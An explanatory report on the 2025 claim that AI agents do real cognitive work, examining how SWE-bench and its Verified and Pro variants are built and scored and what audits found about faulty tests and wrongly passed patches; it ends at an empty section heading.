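# Can AI Agents Do Real Cognitive Work? The 2025 Claims, the Benchmarks Behind Them and Their Limits

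## What was claimed in 2025, and what an AI agent is

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year had seen "the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". He added that writing computer code would never be the same, and predicted systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots at work in the physical world in 2027. He hedged those predictions with "will likely" and "may", but presented the arrival of agents as something that had already happened. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in and produces text) that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, takes in the result, and repeats these steps until it stops.

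In January, Altman had been more careful, writing in *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". That forecast was about how agents would affect companies, while his June sentence was about what agents can do. A firm can have an agent that fixes difficult bugs and still ship no more software than before, if its programmers spend the saved hours checking the fixes or if a shortage of programmers was never what held it back. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, judged the January forecast a failure but granted that agents had become very good at multi-step programming, so one can reject the forecast and still accept much of the June claim.

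Even the June sentence is imprecise, because "real cognitive work" can mean several things. The narrowest reading is that agents complete well-specified tasks, where somebody has written down what to do and how to recognise success. The evidence for that comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can give different systems the same test.

A more demanding standard is that the people who need the work accept what the agent produces. In a shared software project, maintainers look after the code and decide what goes into it. Anyone who wants to change the code sends them a pull request, a proposed change that they review and then merge or reject. They can reject a change that passes every automated test, for example because it duplicates something the project already has. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents, acknowledged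 in *Building effective agents* that automated tests help verify that code functions but that human review "remains crucial" for fitting it to the wider system. Evidence of acceptance has to come from maintainers, clients and employers, or from experts who stand in for them.

Another reading, the closest to the January forecast, is that agents increase what people or firms produce. Altman also made a version of this claim in June, writing that recent systems could "significantly amplify the output of people using them" and that scientists reported being two or three times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence, because a scientist who has spent a month with a new tool has no record of the same month without it. Testing the claim requires comparing similar people or similar tasks with and without agents, preferably with the agents assigned at random.

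An agent can succeed on one of these readings and fail on another. A reviewer may accept an agent's pull request after spending longer reviewing it than writing the code would have taken. An agent may abandon a task halfway but leave a draft that saves someone a morning's work.

### How an agent works

Companies sell many things as agents. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows by who controls the order of the steps. In a workflow, programmers fix the order in advance, for instance by having the model write marketing copy and then translate it. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. That flexibility takes more time and money, but it is useful when nobody can predict how many steps a job will take, as is usually the case when fixing a bug.

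OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the announcement of the company's coding agent, includes a real bug from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user described it in an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request for a feature that a user posts to a project. Astropy lets users combine small mathematical models into larger ones, and one of its functions works out which outputs of the combination depend on which inputs. When the user joined two unrelated straight-line models, the function correctly showed that each output depended only on its own input. When the user placed the joined pair inside a larger model, the function instead showed both outputs depending on both inputs. The user thought this was a bug but was not certain.

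An agent receives that text, a copy of the project's files and an instruction to solve the problem. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes how an early coding agent typically proceeded. At each step the model writes a short passage of reasoning and one command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns its output. The agent usually begins by writing a small script that reproduces the fault, or by searching the project for names that occur in the issue, such as that of the misbehaving function in the astropy case. It opens a likely file, viewing at most a hundred lines at a time, and replaces the lines that seem to cause the fault. Then it runs the script or the project's tests. If the fault persists, it reads further and edits again, and most of a run consists of repeating these steps.

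Finally, the agent submits the difference between the files at the start and at the end. Yang and colleagues capped each attempt at $4 and submitted whatever edits existed when a run hit the cap. Successful runs with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21. Unsuccessful runs averaged 21 steps.

Feedback at each step gives the agent a chance to correct its mistakes, but one mistake also makes others more likely. In the same runs, any attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, and this fell to 57.2% after a single failed edit.

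### The model and its scaffold

In that account, the model produces only the reasoning and the commands. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools, executes the commands, trims the record of earlier steps and ends the run at a limit. Many people call this software the "harness", though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses that word only for the loop and "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions.

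Yang and colleagues measured how much the scaffold matters by holding the model fixed. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. When a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote its fix in one go, it solved 2.67% of the tasks. When the model worked in a loop with a plain command line, it solved 11%, and with SWE-agent's own commands for searching and editing, it solved 18%. One small component, a check that blocks edits with broken syntax, accounted for three of those 18 percentage points.

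The 18% is therefore a result for GPT-4 Turbo and its scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together". A more elaborate scaffold is not always better. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists a later scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, that gives the model only a general command line. It also lists Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, and gets competitive results. Agentless is a workflow rather than an agent by Anthropic's definition, but a benchmark table may well rank it alongside agents.

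### Scores and their margins of error

Every benchmark needs a grader to decide whether an attempt succeeded. The grader can be a program, a person, or another language model with a list of criteria. A good grader checks the result of the run instead of relying on the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it booked the flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved. SWE-agent's pass rate of 18% is 54 tasks out of 300.

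A different 300 tasks would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different it might plausibly have been. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of similar tasks. The score on the sample is then an estimate of the score on the pool. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the standard error of the estimate is

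SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the pool's true rate.

SWE-agent solved 18% of 300 tasks, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points and a wide 95% confidence interval of 13.7% to 22.3%. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, the same agent solved 12.47%, with a narrower interval of 11.1% to 13.8%.

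The same arithmetic applies to the seven-point gap between SWE-agent and the plain command line. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.9 points, and the interval would run from 1.4 to 12.6 points. SWE-agent's interface very probably helped, but with only 300 tasks, the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. But both scaffolds faced the same tasks, and Miller recommends comparing such scores task by task, which usually narrows the interval.

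A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected. It doesn't account for a grader that passes wrong answers, and adding more tasks doesn't correct that error. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for SWE-bench because its 2,294 tasks come from 12 projects. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

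### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Graders are important in training as well as in testing. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model inside Codex, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from a program that checks the result. Researchers call the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its reward as positive for a correct result and zero otherwise. The program can check a mathematics answer by simply comparing it with the known one, and it checks code by running tests.

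The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential version of the approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model tries the same problem several times, and the method scores the attempts against one another. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each pass is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, so the adjustment favours whatever the passing attempts did. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the adjustment favours none of them.

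Long programming tasks are prone to this problem, because a nearly right fix earns the same zero as a useless one. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a reward for passing every test with a reward proportional to the number passed. Partial credit worked better, because the all-or-nothing reward gave the agent too little to learn from. The researchers also tried using two language models, including GPT-4.1, as judges in place of the tests. The judges produced some improvement, but far less than running the code did.

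That last result affects how far we can generalise from programming. Tests let developers train an agent on code at scale by supplying the reward, and they let benchmark designers score the agent easily. A legal memo or a marketing plan can't be tested this way. Better judges than GPT-4.1 may have narrowed the gap since, but programming remains a favourable case, and a good score there is not yet evidence about cognitive work in general. Even within programming, tests miss some things reviewers care about. OpenAI evidently thought so, since it also trained codex-1 to match human style and preferences in pull requests.

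### The agents of 2025 and their successors

Altman named no agents in either post, but by June 2025 several were on sale. OpenAI had released Operator in January, and made it part of ChatGPT in July. Operator used screenshots to navigate its own browser, where it could type, click and scroll. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) suggested using it for chores such as filling out forms and ordering groceries, but warned that it struggled with slideshows and calendars. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, followed in February. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it had completed some tasks in a single pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more of manual work, though the announcement did not say how many tasks it had failed. OpenAI released Codex in May, and it typically took one to 30 minutes per task. OpenAI reported that its own engineers used Codex most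 often for repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests, and told customers that they must still review all of its code by hand before using it.

The models of late 2026 can do much more than this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before their November release, the two models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that a computer can check line by line. Ordinary office work has proved harder for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for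 an employee.

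## How SWE-bench is built and scored

The best-known evidence that agents can program comes from SWE-bench, whose tasks are real issues that programmers have already resolved. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took old pull requests from open-source projects and restored each project's code to its state before the change. They gave a language model the issue and the old code, then checked whether the model's change passed the tests from the original fix. This method produces realistic problems and needs no human grader. It also favours certain kinds of problems, so what a high score means depends a good deal on how the researchers picked the tasks.

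### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023 and chose 12 projects. They preferred popular projects because these tend to have clear guidelines for contributors and plenty of tests. The smallest by number of files is requests, a library for communicating with websites, and the largest is Django, a website-building framework with more than 6,000 files. The 12 projects yielded 93,139 pull requests.

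The first filter was a script that checked each pull request's record on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. It kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. The script detected resolved issues by searching for phrases such as "fixes #24". The test-file condition was essential because SWE-bench relies entirely on tests that the original programmer contributed with the fix. Of the 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 (about 12%) met all three conditions.

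The researchers then split each remaining pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The issue's title and description became the agent's instructions.

Next they had to make the old code run. An old release may need equally old versions of Python and its libraries, so they worked out by hand what each release required. In the rebuilt environment they ran each candidate's tests twice, first on the old code and then with the gold patch added. They discarded candidates that failed to install or run, and kept the rest only if at least one test changed from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests called a function or class that the gold patch had introduced, because an agent couldn't know its name. This probably removed many requests for new features, which tend to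 need new functions.

This second round of filtering left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of the candidates and 2.5% of the original pull requests. Django supplied 850 of them, and Flask, a smaller web framework, supplied 11. The median issue has 140 words, the median codebase has nearly 400,000 lines, and the median gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. Finding the code to change is therefore a large part of the work. The pass rate of the model Claude 2 rose from 1.96% to 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the gold patch had edited instead of files picked by a search program.

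### How the grader reaches a verdict

The agent never sees the tests. Once it submits a patch, the grader restores the old code, adds the tests and the agent's changes, and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue. The regression tests passed both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

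The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, so often only one test checks whether the agent has fixed the issue. The regression tests come only from the test files that the original programmer edited. An agent can therefore break code elsewhere in the project and still be credited with resolving the issue.

Even so, the rule catches some plausible mistakes. In one task, Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted a section wrongly when the user switched on a particular setting. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function but made it behave as though the setting were always on. A test with the setting off exposed the error.

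### One task from issue to verdict

The task django-11451 is short enough to follow all the way through. The issue is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". In Python, None stands for a missing value. The function authenticate is part of Django's login system and receives a username and a password. If the username is missing, the function checks the field that the site uses to identify people, which might be an email address. If that field was empty too, the old code needlessly queried the database for a user with no name.

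The gold patch, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), adds two lines just before the query:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

After an agent submits a patch with a check of this kind, the grader runs its hidden tests. At least one of them must fail on the old code. A natural test for this issue would try to log in without a username and count the database queries, because the old code makes one and the repaired code makes none. The regression tests would check that ordinary logins, for example, still work.

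If the agent put the two lines a little higher, before the function looks in the other field, people could no longer log in on sites that use email addresses. This would still remove the wasted query, but a regression test that logs in by email would fail, and the agent would get no credit.

The gold patch also does slightly more than the request in the title, because it stops when the password is missing as well. An agent that checked only the username would fulfill the request, but it could fail if the hidden tests include a login without a password.

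### How OpenAI chose the Verified subset

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and the hidden test checks for a warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the pull request. An agent that sensibly made the setting work would fail.

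To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with Jimenez and colleagues and recruited 93 developers who knew Python to review a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of those reviewed.

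That left about 540 tasks. To create the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and drew the rest at random. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Some of the increase came from the new set's larger share of quick fixes. But scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, as one would expect if the review had removed tasks that nobody could solve.

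Long tasks were much less likely than short ones to pass the review. The developers estimated that about 22% of the original 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, would take more than an hour. Only 45 of those, about one in eight, ended up in Verified, compared with more than a third of the shorter tasks. Longer tasks are probably more likely to have a vague description or a test that accepts only one particular solution. If so, selecting tasks for clear instructions and fair tests will tend to remove the work that takes engineers longest.

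### What the 500 tasks contain

In a study for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Nearly half come from Django, and five projects account for more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Most of the fixes are small, as the developers' time estimates and the length of the gold patches both indicate:

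| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The estimates may be too low. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had engineers make four of the fixes labelled as taking under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table. The estimates are also for an engineer who knows the codebase, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not say how well its engineers knew the projects.

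Some issues include a suggested fix, which other researchers have criticised as leaking the solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask people who report bugs to suggest a fix, so an engineer would often have the same help. This seems a sound defence of the benchmark's realism, but the suggested fixes are another reason why a solved task may have required little diagnosis.

They conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. This ability is useful but much narrower than software engineering as a whole.

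### What the benchmark leaves out

Every SWE-bench task is one that a project's maintainers already decided was worth doing, because they merged a fix for it. The astropy user whose report appeared in the previous section wasn't sure they had found a bug, but an agent given that report can safely assume there is one. The agent also never has to decide which requests to work on when there isn't time for all of them, or turn down a feature that would make the project worse.

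The agent also cannot talk to anyone, whereas engineers often clarify a vague request by asking the person who made it. It has only the written issue, and the Verified review removed the issues that most needed a conversation. The tasks involve little design, since a typical fix changes a few lines within a structure someone else planned.

The grader runs the tests once, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. Jimenez and colleagues compared 11 attempts by early models with the human fixes and noticed that the models' code took little account of a project's style or of existing code it could have reused. Many of the human fixes also improved the project's structure and prevented later problems. Newer models may well do better, but the score would not show it, because a patch that passes the tests earns the same point whether it is clumsy or elegant. The tasks are also all in Python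 and come from well-known public projects, while most engineers work on private code that no model has seen.

SWE-bench is therefore evidence for the narrowest reading of Altman's claim, that agents complete well-specified tasks. It doesn't measure whether maintainers would accept the work or whether companies produce more software as a result.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI (2026) describes Verified as a standard metric in announcements of leading models. R&D World (2026) collected the figures for mid-2026 models from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models.

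| Date | System | Test set | Pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, without an agent loop | Full SWE-bench | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | Full SWE-bench | 12.47% | Yang and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold | Brand and Denain |
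| Six months to February 2026 | Best reported score | Verified | 74.9% rising to 80.9% | OpenAI |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% | R&D World |

When Altman wrote his June 2025 post, leading agents could solve well over half of these tasks. A year later they could solve nearly all of them. Differences in scaffolds and spending make any two rows harder to compare, but they can't account for a rise from 33% to 95% in under two years.

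Small gaps deserve more caution. The gain from 74.9% to 80.9% is 30 tasks, and by the formula in the previous section, a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 84%. R&D World lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, half a point below Mythos 5, although the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some testers also run slightly different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, reports results on 484 of the 500. Epoch also substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a model's scores from before and after that date may differ even if the model is unchanged.

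OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores that same month because it had found faulty tests and signs that models had seen solutions in training. By June the benchmark also had little room left to show improvement, because a model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) kept the fail-to-pass and regression tests but selected tasks differently. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Pro excludes such tasks, and its gold patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, with a cap on the number from each, so no project dominates as Django does in Verified.

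Deng and colleagues also tried to avoid code that models had seen in training. They published 731 tasks from 11 public projects and withheld 858 from another 12. They chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, because they expected AI companies to be wary of training on such code. The remaining 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases they bought from startups. They publish the scores for these tasks but not the code.

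Larger tasks allow more valid solutions, and hidden tests may accept only one of them. Pro deals with this by giving the agent much more detailed instructions. One task asks for Google Books as an extra data source for Open Library. The instructions name a function the agent must write and specify exactly when the site should fall back on Google Books. In runs with a limit of $2 per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That probably explains much of it, but some of the added requirements are decisions about how the software should behave, which an engineer on an ordinary project would have to make or ask somebody about.

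OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure makes the rise look steeper than it was. It matches GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting under the $2 limit. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%. A rise from about 44% to 80% is still large, and it came from newer models and from the scaffolds and budgets their developers chose.

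By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.0%, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* page, which cites Anthropic's system card. Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort and averaged five trials. Scale AI runs models on a common setup, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best score, 61.5%. Muse Spark scored 51.5% on the startups' private code, as the software vendor Morph reports. The 93.0% and 61.5% scores come from different models as well as different setups, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the setup. Muse Spark's ten-point drop on private code is more informative because the model is the same, although the startups' tasks may simply be harder. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of Pro, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are faulty.

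### Other languages and newer issues

Several other benchmarks extend the method beyond Python. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes SWE-bench Multilingual as having 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, including Java, Rust and C++. That is enough tasks for an overall score, but each language has only about 33 on average. If an agent solved half the tasks in one language, the 95% confidence interval would extend 17 percentage points either way. Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, so it allows more precise comparisons between languages.

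SWE-bench-Live is meant to keep the tasks recent. Jimenez and colleagues had expected researchers to keep adding issues more recent than a model's training data, which the model could not have memorised. But rebuilding old software by hand is slow, and Verified has never changed. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes how SWE-bench-Live and a similar project, SWE-rebench, use agents to collect new issues and set up the environments. This makes frequent updates practical, but scores are harder to compare because one from March and one from September may refer to different tasks. Automated collection also makes it harder to have three developers read every task, so more vague issues and unfair tests are likely to get through unless other checks replace that review.

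## What passing the hidden tests shows about a code change

Hidden tests can reject a change that does what the issue asked, usually because the original programmer wrote them with one solution in mind. They can also accept a wrong change because none of them covers the case in which it fails. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of how well tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones, calls the first error "solution bias" and the second "weak specification". It points out that either can occur even when the tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Wrongful rejections lower an agent's score and wrongful acceptances raise it, so a benchmark with many of both could produce a plausible average while misjudging many patches. The tests also can't detect whether a working change is one that maintainers may refuse to merge.

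### Correct changes that fail

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its tests rejected too much correct work. The company had examined the 138 tasks that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any person or model. OpenAI published its results as percentages of the 138, and the other columns below are calculated from those.

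| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow (they require one particular implementation) | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide (they check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention) | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The hidden tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. Python programmers can label a value with its type, such as text, and a user complained that the diagrams left these labels out. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent corrects the diagrams but gives its helper a different name, the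 test file crashes on loading and the agent gets no credit. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks of this sort when they built SWE-bench, but their filter missed this one, and so did the three developers who reviewed it for Verified.

The hidden tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the agent is asked to fix. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and one of its functions finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that when this remainder is zero, the function omitted zero as a solution. The pull request that fixed this bug also resolved two other issues with the same function. The agent receives only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug they were told about but failed the tests for the other two.

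The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose them because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, so they were likely to include unfair tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. The real share could be somewhat higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can find.

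If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026, so it must have passed at least about 60 of them. Some were presumably just difficult, since a good programmer can often guess what a project's maintainers would want. Guessing the name of a function that the issue never mentions is much harder. Models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, which the next section examines.

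### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, had more faulty tasks. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited its 731 public tasks, starting with an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation based on an estimate that 30% of the tasks were broken.

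This 30% is a share of all the public tasks, so the comparable figure for Verified is 16%, not the 59.4%. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI selected tasks for review differently in the two audits and counted some faults in Pro that it had not counted in Verified.

The detailed instructions for Pro's tasks don't always match the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project. The instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

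Other faults in Pro make scores too high. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault engineers most often chose was that the tests barely check the requested feature. The figure was 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures may be too low, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that are too easy to pass produce few failures to examine.

The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that overly lenient tests were among the most common problems. In one task, the agent must change NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums, so that people can register with an invitation alone, without an email address. Both tests for the feature supply an email address, so neither checks whether registration works without one. The post also found an incorrect test. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and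 off, had a rule called "is not one of" that behaved exactly like "is one of". The project later corrected this, but SWE-Bench Pro uses the tests from before the correction, so an agent that implements the rule properly will fail them.

### Wrong changes that pass

The developers who reviewed tasks for Verified rated how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, but not how likely they were to accept invalid ones, so the review gave little protection against the second error. The median SWE-bench task has only one test for whether the agent fixed the issue, which makes it easier for an invalid solution to pass.

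In an early study, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan and colleagues (2024) manually reviewed the roughly 112 patches that SWE-agent and GPT-4 had used to pass tasks in Verified. They judged 12.5% of the patches wrong and another 9.8% incomplete.

Reading patches is slow, so later researchers looked for ways to automate the search. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had already passed. Whenever an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results, two of the researchers studied the code to decide whether the original tests had missed something.

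One gap in the tests involved a task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. An agent's patch removed missing values from the lists of x and y values separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test, which had missing values in both lists, but failed a new test with a missing value only in x.

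UTBoost found weak tests in 26 tasks of Verified and 23 of Lite, or 36 in all, counting shared tasks once. It also found that SWE-bench's software misread many test results, for instance when one result ran over two lines of the log. Correcting both problems showed that 345 patches that had counted as passes were wrong, 169 of them on Verified. Scores changed little. The leading agent on Verified dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the agent in second place.

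Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied fewer agents in more detail. They first took the 877 patches with which three leading agents had passed tasks in Verified and ran all of each project's tests on them, instead of only the tests in files that the original programmer had edited. This alone showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong. One patch for Django changed how it encodes session data, such as the record that a visitor has logged in. An existing function apparently could no longer decode the result, but SWE-bench never ran the file that contained the test for that function.

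Next, Wang and colleagues compared the behavior of each patch with that of the gold patch. They used a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other, and ran each test 20 times to exclude those with inconsistent results. They found such tests for 29.6% of the patches, or 260. In one case, SymPy rejected points with ordinary coordinates when the user had turned automatic evaluation off, because a check for imaginary numbers didn't work correctly in that mode. The gold patch fixed the check. The agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would then accept points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

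A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were certainly right. Half of the wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. The researchers could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify what should happen where the two patches differed.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are certainly wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the projects' own tests but did not show up in the comparison, which brings the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. On this estimate, the agents' scores were about six percentage points too high. But if all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

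*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author with *UTBoost*, used a stronger model, GPT-5, to write tests for untested code near each change. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro the average drop was slightly larger, so the harder benchmark did not have better tests.

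Tests written to catch more wrong patches can also reject more correct ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the gold patch. The 19.8% is the result after they rewrote these tests. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 15.2% of the patches.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One issue was a request to change how the Django framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't, so those patches fail if somebody has set the password as a number. *SWE-ABS* counts all 25 as wrong. The request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and Wang and colleagues might well have put these patches among their undecided cases.

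Much of the difference between the estimates therefore comes from how hard the researchers searched for faulty patches and how they treated questions that the issue left open. For agents up to the end of 2025, it seems reasonable to estimate that 10% to 20% of the patches that passed Verified did not do what they should. This also affects comparisons between agents, because some produce more faulty patches than others.

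### What maintainers thought of the patches

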